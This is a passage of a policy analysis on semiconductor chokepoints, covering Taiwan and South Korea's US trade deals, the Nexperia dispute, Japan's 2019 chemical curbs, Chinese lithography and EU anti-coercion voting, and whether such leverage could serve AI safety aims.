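Taiwan's gains soon lost value. Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the deal had reduced. The United States replaced them with a temporary 10 per cent tariff, and then in July with new duties on 60 economies. *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the White House justified the new duties by saying these economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban. Taiwan had promised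 in February to ban those imports.

Taiwan's rate was 10 per cent, the bottom of the range, so its promises may have helped. But Cheng said this rate was not final, because it depended on a separate American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). The agreement also needed review by Taiwan's legislature, where the tariff changes for American cars were still stuck in July.

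The best evidence of Taiwan's leverage is that American data centres mostly do not pay the US tariff on advanced chips. In January 2026 the United States put a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of these chips but exempted those for use in its own data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of the year. The figure covers imports from all countries, but it shows how much the American AI industry would lose if its government taxed these goods heavily.

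Taiwan did not have to make threats to get this exemption, but it cannot count on keeping it. Stan (2026) notes in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that an American review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July and had not appeared by late August. In June, Cheng asked the United States to settle Taiwan's quotas and exemptions before imposing wider chip tariffs. In September, Lutnick said that the administration was drawing up new chip tariffs, and that companies that built in America might get relief while the rest should expect to pay.

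### Export controls as part of the price

Under the agreement, Taiwan will also change its export law to align its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with the American foreign direct product rule, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). It will make no agreements with China on technologies such as AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

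With the second promise, Taiwan gave up the possibility of an AI agreement with China, apparently even one on safety. Taiwan's relations with Beijing had always made it an unlikely go-between of the kind Tran describes.

Before the new controls, Taiwan did not criminalise unauthorised exports of AI chips to China. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026) reported in June that officials were considering much stricter rules to stop smuggling. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026) reported that Taiwan's leaders were uneasy about restricting an industry that had given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market. Beijing accused Taiwan's governing party of pushing for economic decoupling.

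In October the government went ahead with a plan to add AI servers and the latest chips to its control list, with penalties of up to five years in prison for smuggling them. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* quotes Kung explaining that Taiwan had "made quite some commitments" in the trade agreement. In November, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry was still planning the wider alignment with the American rule.

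These controls use Taiwan's law to support an American policy, as the Dutch controls on DUV machines used Dutch law. They also give Taiwan a legal power it lacked, to license exports of AI servers. Taiwan could later attach its own conditions to those licenses, although it would risk its tariff terms if it used them against American customers.

### South Korea's memory

SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and demand from AI companies has made ordinary memory scarce too. SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026, and a year later Tom's Hardware still covered the "RAM shortage" as a regular topic.

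A shortage strengthens South Korea's position because Micron has little spare capacity. An American company that lost its Korean HBM would have to outbid Micron's existing customers, and total supply would still be too small. The loss would do less damage when there is no shortage.

A halt would also be expensive for South Korea. Bernstein estimates that the two companies earned about $16 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $180 million a day. They could recover some of this by using the same factories to make ordinary memory, which also sells at high prices in a shortage, but the change would take time. Both would also risk permanently losing their best customers to Micron.

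There is no public sign that the South Korean government has threatened such a halt. The United States, however, made threats despite the shortage. In January 2026 Lutnick said that memory makers could build in America or pay a 100 per cent tariff.

South Korea obtained some protection in its trade deal with the United States, set out in a joint fact sheet in November 2025. The United States said that any tariffs on Korean chips would be no worse than those in a later deal with a country that traded at least as many chips, which in practice meant Taiwan. South Korea could therefore benefit from whatever Taiwan negotiated, but it also promised $350 billion in investment. Its leading role in memory chips was only one of many issues in the talks, and its shipyards featured at least as prominently.

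Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that the United States depends on Korean memory chips just as South Korea depends on American processors, models and cloud services, and that this should restrain both countries. It advises against using such positions to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid. The tariff threat suggests that dependence on Korean memory has not restrained the United States much so far.

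Supplying memory chips has also not secured South Korea access to frontier models. In June 2026 an American export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Brookings mentions no exception for countries that supply the hardware. Assured access is only the second of the four results on the scale for judging influence.

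### Permission to run factories in China

South Korea's memory makers also depend on factories in China much more than TSMC does, which makes them vulnerable. Samsung makes roughly a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. These factories are too large to replace quickly, and they need American tools and spare parts.

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it exempted the two companies for one year. In 2023 it replaced the exemption with a standing authorisation that let them import approved equipment without applying for a licence each time. The South Korean government had lobbied for this arrangement, which was a real gain because Chinese competitors could not get the same tools.

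On 29 August 2025, four days after President Lee Jae-myung visited the White House, the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the authorisations at the end of the year, calling them a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage. It said it would license equipment to keep the existing factories running but did not intend to allow expansion or upgrades.

South Korea asked for a workable replacement and received a partial one. In late December 2025 the United States approved the companies' equipment shipments for 2026. This spared them from applying for every delivery, but a one-year approval lets Washington set new conditions every year. The companies also have less reason to invest in a factory that they may not be able to equip the year after next. In November 2026 DIGITIMES reported that American curbs were complicating a $45 billion SK hynix plan for flash memory.

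South Korea could hardly have responded by using its own chokepoint. If it had slowed HBM deliveries to Nvidia, the United States could have blocked the next shipment of parts to Wuxi or Xi'an, as well as imposing tariffs. South Korea's chipmakers also need foreign chemicals, and Japan had restricted exports of some of them in 2019.

American law applies to Korean memory that never enters the United States. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of HBM to China, setting a technical threshold low enough to cover every type then in production. It used the foreign direct product rule to extend the restriction to memory made in South Korea. Samsung had more to lose than SK hynix, which was selling most of its HBM to Nvidia.

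Korean HBM can still reach China inside a finished processor if the United States allows its sale. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, contains HBM. The United States imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in 2025 and later reversed this. Korean memory sales rose or fell with those decisions, which Washington made as part of its own dealings with China and Nvidia.

### Differences between the two states

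South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops there. Taiwan has no such treaty, and American law provides for selling it defensive weapons but leaves open whether the United States would fight for it. Taiwan has more to fear from a dispute with the United States than South Korea does, because the United States could abandon it without breaking a formal promise. But a threat to withdraw some of the troops might be enough to make South Korea concede.

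The companies' foreign factories weaken the two governments in different ways. TSMC is building factories in the United States, which wants to depend less on Taiwan. Chips that TSMC makes and packages in Arizona for American customers never enter Taiwan, so Taiwan cannot block them by refusing an export permit. Taiwan can still control new manufacturing processes, but each completed factory reduces the damage that a halt in shipments from Taiwan would do.

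South Korea has kept more of its strongest product, HBM, at home. SK hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, but most production remains in South Korea and subject to its export law. South Korea's weakness is its companies' older factories in China, which give the United States something to withhold. It could reduce this weakness by moving production home over several years, whereas Taiwan's agreement commits its companies to keep expanding in America.

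South Korea is better placed than Taiwan to make a limited threat, such as delaying HBM deliveries during a shortage, because it has a larger economy, a formal ally and a product that buyers would miss quickly. But shortages end as companies build new factories, and Samsung and SK hynix are spending heavily on them.

### No link to AI safety so far

None of the disputes described here involved a demand about how developers test, secure or release frontier models. Taiwan acted against South Africa over a diplomatic office and against Huawei and SMIC on security grounds. In talks with the United States, it wanted lower tariffs and limits on how much production it would have to move. South Korea wanted equipment for its factories and protection from tariffs. The US trade representative's summary of the agreement with Taiwan mentions AI only as a field for Taiwanese investment.

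Officials in either government may have connected chips with AI safety in private, or in a statement that attracted little notice. But a serious attempt to make chip supplies depend on a safety rule would have been hard to keep quiet, because it would have alarmed buyers and investors.

South Korea is the more surprising case because it hosted an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024 and passed its own AI law, yet appears to have kept that work separate from its memory chip exports. The closest Taiwan comes to linking exports with AI governance is its planned licensing of AI servers, which would require officials to ask who is buying the hardware. The purpose is to stop smuggling to China, and the announced plans don't require officials to ask what models the buyer intends to train.

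## How retaliation and substitution weaken a chokepoint

A supplier can lose its leverage in two ways. The other side can retaliate until the supplier prefers to give in, or it can get the product somewhere else. Both have happened in recent disputes over chips and chip materials, though most of the products were far easier to replace than an EUV machine.

### The Dutch order on Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as the transistors and diodes that control current in cars and household electronics. It is based in Nijmegen, but the Chinese company Wingtech owns it. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

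On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. This allowed him to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European enterprise (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the order also barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel for a year. Normal production could continue. The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

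The day before the order, the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. This covered Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, was on the list. The Dutch government was seeking an exemption for Nexperia. According to records from the later court case, American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave before Nexperia could get one. The ministry denied that the United States had influenced its order.

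Executives at Nexperia also went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October the chamber suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

### China's export ban

In early October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Caixin Global (2025) estimates that the company has only about 5 per cent of the world market for this kind of automotive chip, but a modern car has hundreds of control units that contain its parts. Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) reported that companies such as Volkswagen and Bosch might need months to switch to a rival's chips.

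On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that its members might have to stop production within days (Transport Topics, 2025). Honda had already suspended production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, which made more than 190,000 vehicles the year before (Saha, 2025). China was responding to a Dutch order, but much of the damage fell on German and Japanese companies, which gave their governments their own reasons to want a quick settlement.

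The breakthrough came when China promised, in a trade deal with the United States, to let Nexperia's Chinese factories resume exports. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities and the steps they had taken to restore supplies.

The ban seems to have pushed the minister to suspend the order after seven weeks, even without a lasting settlement at Nexperia, but it did not give Wingtech back control of the company. The court's measures stayed in force, and the Dutch government could say it had no power to lift them. An independent court can thus protect a small state from some pressure, because the government can't offer to reverse a decision it doesn't control.

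### The dispute in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia and upheld Zhang's suspension (Reuters, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia, upholds previous decisions*, 2026). In its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal said it had found signs that Zhang had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and stopped honouring agreements with the economics ministry. It added that the minister's order had played no role in its decision.

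By then the company had split in practice. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the Chinese side, which began looking for other suppliers and had restarted the Dongguan plant by September 2026. Nexperia is meanwhile adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The split was expensive for Wingtech, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was 94 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

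Both sides have also gone to court. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. In November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies, alleging that they had built a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim.

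The latest ruling came on 11 November 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. The order carries fines of up to €300 million, according to Wingtech. The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed to run Nexperia could look for investors. Wingtech says these officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny trying to divide the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

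Both sides in the Nexperia dispute weakened their leverage by using it once. Another ban on exports from Dongguan would probably do less damage than the first, because Nexperia's customers now have more sources outside China. Cutting off European wafers would also hurt the Chinese side less than it did in 2025.

### Rare earths and lithography machines

China can also retaliate against the companies that make chipmaking equipment. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and some lasers. ASML's machines use such magnets to move wafers with nanometre precision.

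On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government issued its order on DUV machines, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. American controls had given China at least as much reason to act, so the timing does not show that the Netherlands was the target.

In October 2025 China went much further, announcing that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, much like the US de minimis rule. Officials would judge applications case by case if the materials were for chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for the machines that make them. In November 2025, after the deal with the United States, China suspended these rules for a year, but it kept the licence requirement it had introduced in April for seven rare earths.

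The threat has returned with the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress meant to stop ASML from selling DUV machines to China. In *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who thinks China might respond by withholding rare earths. The Netherlands would then suffer for a policy the United States chose.

ASML can protect itself for a while by stockpiling, because each machine needs only small amounts of these metals. But it would have to make sure thousands of suppliers did the same. China also has some reason to hold back, since its chipmakers want DUV machines and spare parts from ASML. If the MATCH Act ended those sales, China would have less to lose by cutting off the company's materials.

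The United States has even more ways to put pressure on ASML, starting with the light source from San Diego. Lewis-Kraus also describes a thought experiment by European researchers in which the Pentagon comes to see losing control over ASML's machines as a danger comparable to nuclear proliferation, and Washington then tries to impose joint governance on the company. The scenario is not a forecast, but it suggests that a great power might go beyond trade sanctions and try to take control of a chokepoint it considers vital.

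### Japan's curbs on chip materials

Substitution is easier to measure in a dispute that began in July 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korea. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive film used in lithography, and fluorinated polyimide is used in flexible displays. Japanese companies could previously export them under bulk licences but now needed a separate licence for each contract. Japan said South Korea was failing to control the resale of sensitive goods. Press reports linked the curbs to a dispute over compensation for Korean forced labour during the Second World War.

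The table uses South Korean trade statistics from Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | Share in 2022 | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | Korean producers, after early imports from Taiwan |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | Imports through Belgium, with Korean production starting in late 2022 |
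| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Korean producers |

The curbs were already in force for half of 2019, so the table understates some of the change. In the 12 months before the curbs, Japan's share was 42.9 per cent for hydrogen fluoride and 92.9 per cent for photoresist, according to Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*. The trade publication SemiMedia (2025) reports that the photoresist share had fallen to 65.4 per cent by 2024.

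These shares alone cannot show what the curbs caused. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) estimates how much Japan would have exported without the curbs. It finds that they cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 87.9 per cent, but finds no large decline in exports of the other two materials. Japanese producers sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States instead. The study finds no fall in Japan's production of semiconductor-related goods, and Korean production rose.

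### Replacement and rerouting

Hydrogen fluoride is the clearest case of real replacement. The Korean companies Soulbrain and SK Materials began mass-producing very pure grades in 2020. Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking were worth $8.3 million in 2022, nearly 88 per cent less than in 2018.

Japanese photoresist was harder to replace. South Korea spent more on it in 2020 than in 2018, and spending reached $367 million in 2021, Asia Business Daily reported. Japan's share of imports fell because South Korea's purchases from other countries grew faster. In Makioka and Zhang's figures for 2018, South Korea paid about $150 a kilogram for Japanese photoresist and $5 for Chinese, which suggests that these were very different products and helps explain why replacement was hard.

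Some of the new supply was still Japanese. *Imec jv said to be supplying photoresist to Samsung* (2019) relays a report that Samsung had found a source in Belgium, believed to be a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and a Belgian research centre. JSR has since begun building a photoresist plant in South Korea, according to DIGITIMES. Professor Jeong In-gyo of Inha University told Asia Business Daily that South Korea had rerouted the three materials or changed suppliers, rather than perfectly replacing them. Jeong estimated that this made them 10 to 20 per cent more expensive.

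Rerouted trade can weaken a government's control over exports even if the company keeps its market position. Japan's export rules reportedly did not cover the plant in Belgium, so JSR kept a customer while the Japanese government lost some control. The same could happen to the Netherlands if ASML assembled more machines abroad.

Japan ended the curbs in March 2023, during a visit by the South Korean president, Yoon Suk-yeol. Yoon's government had just proposed paying the wartime labourers through a Korean foundation instead of forcing Japanese companies to pay. It is doubtful that the curbs led to this concession, because Yoon had campaigned on better relations with Japan and South Korea's chip industry had already survived more than three years of restrictions.

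### China's own lithography

EUV machines are much harder to replace than any of these chemicals. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The machine took up nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. According to the report, former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered the technology, and the team had taken parts from older ASML machines. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

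Generating the light was an achievement, but a usable machine must also focus it with almost perfect mirrors, align dozens of layers and run for weeks without long stops. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and chips made with EUV reached the market in volume only in 2019. China may need less time, because it knows that the method works and has hired people who helped develop it. It can also accept a worse machine than TSMC would, because the Chinese government might subsidise an EUV machine that is slow and expensive to run in order to supply Huawei with AI processors.

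No Chinese company had finished a rival EUV machine by October 2026, when Farrell wrote that only ASML could build them. China is closer to replacing ASML's DUV machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. Yuliangsheng designed it for 28-nanometre chips, but SMIC could in principle print finer patterns with repeated exposures. Still, the MATCH Act suggests that China needs ASML's DUV machines, because Congress would have little reason to ban their sale if Chinese factories could buy equally good ones at home.

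SMIC has also used ASML's DUV machines as a partial substitute for EUV to make 7-nanometre chips. Losing access to EUV therefore did not end China's production of AI processors.

A Chinese EUV machine would reduce Dutch leverage over China, but it would hardly affect Dutch leverage over the United States. American companies and TSMC could not realistically depend on Chinese lithography, whatever its quality. If the Dutch wanted to influence American frontier AI developers, the relevant substitutes would be American and Japanese ones.

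### Rival methods elsewhere

None of those substitutes is close to replacing ASML. Canon has not persuaded the big contract manufacturers to adopt its stamping machines. Substrate, an American start-up, wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator and hopes to start mass production in 2028. Even if its method works in a laboratory, Substrate will have to match the speed and reliability that ASML has developed with its customers over decades.

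Another American company, xLight, is developing a light source for lithography machines like ASML's, based on a particle accelerator. In December 2025 the US government agreed to invest up to $150 million in the company. The light source would not replace these machines, but it could give the United States a greater share of their most valuable technology, which would make it even harder for the Dutch to resist American pressure.

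The United States would also have a better start than China if it had to replace ASML, because the light source in ASML's machines already comes from San Diego. It would still lack Zeiss's mirrors and ASML's Dutch engineers. A serious attempt would probably take many years, but a Dutch threat to withhold machines is one of the few events that could persuade Congress to fund it.

### Whether controls speed up substitution

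China's experience suggests that controls encourage substitution. Chinese chipmakers used to prefer foreign equipment because it was better, which left domestic toolmakers with few customers. When governments restricted the foreign equipment, Chinese toolmakers gained a market. Reuters reported in late December 2025 that Chinese authorities were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

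But China was pursuing independence in chips well before the United States pressed the Dutch over EUV. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015. Some of its progress since then would have happened without the controls. Controls also make substitution harder, since Chinese engineers have fewer foreign machines to study and chipmakers have to work with worse tools. It is difficult to say how much each effect matters, because we can't observe how China's chip industry would have developed without controls.

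The Korean case allows a better comparison and suggests the answer depends on the product. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) examined Korean listed companies that could make the restricted materials. After the curbs, these companies expanded production capacity and their sales rose, but they did not spend more on research. Government subsidies did not raise research spending either.

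Export controls therefore seem to stimulate domestic production mainly when a country already has most of the necessary knowledge and lacks only a reason to build the factory. That was true of hydrogen fluoride and, to a lesser extent, is true of DUV machines in China. EUV requires new knowledge, and the Korean study gives little reason to expect controls to produce it quickly. But the study covers only the short term, and the Chinese government can finance research for much longer than a private company would.

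The way a government introduces export controls may matter as much as their strength. In 2023 the Dutch government gave months of notice before its controls took effect, and ASML's Chinese customers used the time to buy machines. Advance notice of this kind gives buyers a reason to find substitutes and time to stock up on the equipment they need to keep producing until they do. A threat that a government never carries out could have a similar effect, because buyers learn that their supply is unsafe without losing any of it.

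### The economic security dilemma

Farrell, Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan widened this argument in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. According to Farrell's post summarising their case, they criticise what they call the "chokepoint view", in which each government tries to control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to its rivals. They argue that this view makes governments focus on what leverage they have and overlook what happens when everyone builds up leverage at once.

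Their model is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in military affairs. When a state arms itself for protection, neighbours unsure of its intentions do the same, and all end up less safe. Farrell credits David Bulman and Matt Ferchen with independently applying the idea to economic security. When one state restricts chip equipment, another may restrict the metals needed to make it. Both then pay for stockpiles and duplicate factories, and each sees the other's precautions as preparation for the next dispute.

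The Nexperia dispute fits this pattern closely. The Dutch minister issued the order to keep chips available in an emergency. China took it as an attack on a Chinese investor and stopped exports of the chips, which caused the kind of shortage the order was meant to prevent.

But a government can accept all of this and still have good reason not to give up its chokepoints first, because it would remain exposed if others kept theirs. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argues, in the account of Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, that the conduct of the great powers leaves other countries little choice but to band together. Mutual vulnerability can also bring restraint. The United States and China reached a truce after each had shown that it could hurt the other. In November 2025 the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended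 its new rare-earth rules.

That truce is better evidence about great powers than about small ones. The Netherlands had a direct interest in Nexperia, but the United States and China decided when its chip shipments would resume. The Dutch had not shown in that dispute that they could do serious harm or withstand retaliation.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A stockpile of rare earths or a second packaging plant protects a country without threatening anyone, so the Dutch government could reduce its exposure to retaliation this way without alarming ASML's customers. A new power to stop exports, however, could be used for defense or offense. Customers would also be harder to reassure if the government attached political conditions to machines, because those that accepted one condition would have to worry about further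 ones.

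## Whether the European Union strengthens the Dutch position

If the United States retaliates against the Netherlands, the European Union (EU) can respond as well. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, while the EU has 450 million and bought roughly €800 billion worth of American goods and services in 2024. An American government could ignore Dutch countermeasures much more easily than European ones. But the EU can take countermeasures only if enough members agree, and the Dutch government still issues the licences for ASML's machines.

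### What other members can add

EU countries share one trade policy, so an American tariff on Dutch goods would also start a dispute with the EU. The EU could answer with tariffs on American farm products and aircraft, or restrict American cloud and software companies, which earn far more in Europe as a whole than in the Netherlands.

Other members could also share the losses. In the invented bargaining example, the small state's threat was not credible under heavier retaliation, because the state would have lost 45 units to gain 40. If its partners took over 10 of the 30 units of retaliation, its loss would fall to 35 and the threat would be credible again. A European counter-threat could have the same effect by persuading the large state to retaliate less.

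The EU has no standing fund to compensate member states for economic retaliation. When Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under its own name in 2021, China blocked much of Lithuania's trade. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization and later let it lapse. The Commission also allowed Lithuania to support affected companies with €130 million of Lithuania's own money. Partners that did compensate the Netherlands would probably want a say in what the Dutch demanded, and might insist on something more useful to them than an AI safety rule.

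The EU also cannot issue or refuse an ordinary export licence for the Netherlands, so Washington can easily press the Dutch government separately. In 2023 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, wanted to move towards EU-level controls, Air Freight News reported. Three years later the Dutch ministry still described its controls as based on the EU regulation "and additional national measures", according to a report carried by Euronext.

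ASML has mixed expectations of the EU. Its senior EU lobbyist has dismissed the EU's performance on economic security (Bermingham, *European Union not in ‘Champions League’ of economic security, ASML rep says*). Chief executive Christophe Fouquet, however, hoped the Dutch government and the EU would start to push back successfully against American restrictions (Van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU*).

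### How much a Dutch vote counts

Ministers from the member states vote on trade measures in the Council of the EU. A Commission proposal needs a qualified majority, which means 55 per cent of the states (15 of the 27) with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. At least four states that together represent more than 35 per cent of the population can block it. Thirteen states of any size can also block it, because only 14 would be left to vote in favour. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

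The table uses rounded population shares for 2025.

| Group | States | Population | Can block? | Can adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1 | 4.0% | No | No |
| Netherlands, Germany, France | 3 | 37.8% | No, one state short | No |
| Netherlands, Germany, France, Belgium | 4 | 40.4% | Yes | No |
| Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Poland | 4 | 36.1% | Yes | No |
| Netherlands, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal, Sweden | 6 | 45.2% | Yes | No |

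The Netherlands cannot block a proposal alone, but it can with three well-chosen partners. This would help if, for example, the Commission proposed putting all exports of chipmaking equipment under EU control. It would not help the Dutch get countermeasures against the United States, because they would have to win the vote to get those.

The six states in the last row are the Netherlands and the governments that supported it against the MATCH Act in November 2026. To adopt a countermeasure, they would need nine more states that together have about 20 per cent of the EU's population, such as Italy and eight smaller members. Germany, Italy, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which together have 36.2 per cent of the population, could block one.

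The rules are different for foreign-policy sanctions, which normally require unanimity. There the Dutch have a veto, but so does every other member.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU created the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023, for cases like Lithuania's. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision.

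1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council to confirm this by qualified majority. Ministers normally have eight weeks.
3. The EU asks the foreign government to stop and tries to settle the matter through talks, mediation or a court.
4. If that fails, the Commission can choose countermeasures. Member states vote on them in a committee, where a qualified majority against them would stop them.
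5. The Commission suspends or ends the countermeasures once the coercion stops.

With six months for the talks, the whole procedure could take about a year, although the EU could move faster in an emergency.

The possible countermeasures include tariffs and limits on public contracts, services, investment and intellectual property. The EU can also restrict exports, even of goods already under export control. This could fill a gap in Dutch law, because the Dutch government would struggle to stop an EUV machine going to Intel. The EU's general authorisation probably covers the sale, but an EU countermeasure could block it.

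The instrument lets other Europeans use the Dutch chokepoint as well as defend it, which could be uncomfortable for the Netherlands. A qualified majority could confirm that the United States was coercing another member, and the Commission could then propose to withhold ASML's machines. The Dutch have only 4 per cent of the EU's population, so they would need many allies to prevent it.

As of January 2026, the EU had never used its anti-coercion instrument. It came closest during the 2025 tariff dispute with the United States, when France favoured a harder line while governments such as Italy's preferred to negotiate. Exporters feared a wider trade war, and European governments needed American weapons and intelligence for Ukraine. The EU prepared ordinary counter-tariffs but settled in July for an American tariff of 15 per cent on most of its goods. In a joint statement with the United States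 that August, it also said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. That makes it harder for the EU to object in principle when Washington asks for stricter controls.

The instrument is meant to deter coercion, so supporters can argue that its lack of use might be a sign of success. That is hard to believe for 2025, when the United States imposed its tariffs anyway.

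### ASML and Greenland

On 17 January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with a 10 per cent tariff from 1 February. It would rise to 25 per cent in June unless they accepted an American purchase of Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. The threat closely matched the EU's definition of coercion, and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the EU to use its anti-coercion instrument. Some commentators went further and proposed cutting off American access to ASML's machines.

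The proposal was attractive because tariffs on American goods would also raise prices for Europeans, whereas the United States can get EUV machines only from ASML. It wants more advanced chip factories at home, and Intel, TSMC and Samsung need those machines to equip them. Even a delay in deliveries would have embarrassed a government that had promised to revive American manufacturing.

But the threatened tariff was only two weeks away, and a halt in deliveries would have taken longer than that to hurt chip factories. The United States could also have responded by withholding ASML's light source. A cut-off would have shown every customer that a dispute unrelated to chips could interrupt their supply, and ASML and its suppliers in Germany would have borne much of the cost of defending Danish territory. European governments might have accepted this to protect a member's borders, but they would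 be less likely to accept it for a testing rule.

Trump dropped the tariff threat on 21 January after meeting Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general. The EU had not opened the coercion procedure. Share prices had fallen sharply, some Republicans in Congress objected to the plan, and the EU had counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods ready from the year before. Any of these could have mattered more than talk of using ASML as leverage, which no European government had formally adopted as policy.

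### The Semicon Coalition

In March 2025 the Netherlands and eight other EU members, including Germany, France and Italy, formed the Semicon Coalition to coordinate their chip policies. By the end of September all 27 members had signed its declaration. They asked the Commission to revise the European Chips Act, the 2023 law that supports chip production and research, and called for faster subsidy approval, more training, and closer cooperation with friendly countries.

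Getting 27 signatures in about six months was a diplomatic success for the Dutch, though the Commission had already been planning a revision. The declaration was easy to sign because it asked governments to help an industry without requiring any of them to accept losses. It created no common export licence and no duty to support a member under pressure.

The coalition may have made it easier to find allies later, but its founders only partly overlap with the countries that backed the Dutch in November 2026. Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch but were not founders, and the published list of backers does not include the founders Italy, Spain, Poland, Austria and Finland. There was no vote, so their absence may only mean that they said less.

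### What the MATCH Act would require

The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced, would force the Netherlands to choose between changing its own controls and letting the United States impose controls. American officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and factories the act covers. They would begin talks with allied supplier countries at once, and after 150 days would have to tell Congress which allies had not adopted matching controls.

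For those countries, the United States would then claim jurisdiction over the equipment itself, which it could do through a de minimis threshold of zero and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). It could also restrict how a foreign manufacturer uses essential American components, such as the light source in ASML's machines, and so control what ASML does with the finished machine.

The bill covers all DUV immersion machines, regardless of overlay, and requires a policy of refusing licences for China. The Dutch also control most of these machines but judge each sale separately. An exemption for existing factories owned by companies from outside China would protect plants such as SK hynix's in Wuxi.

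The text as introduced would also end servicing at the factories it covers, including all Huawei and SMIC factories. It defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

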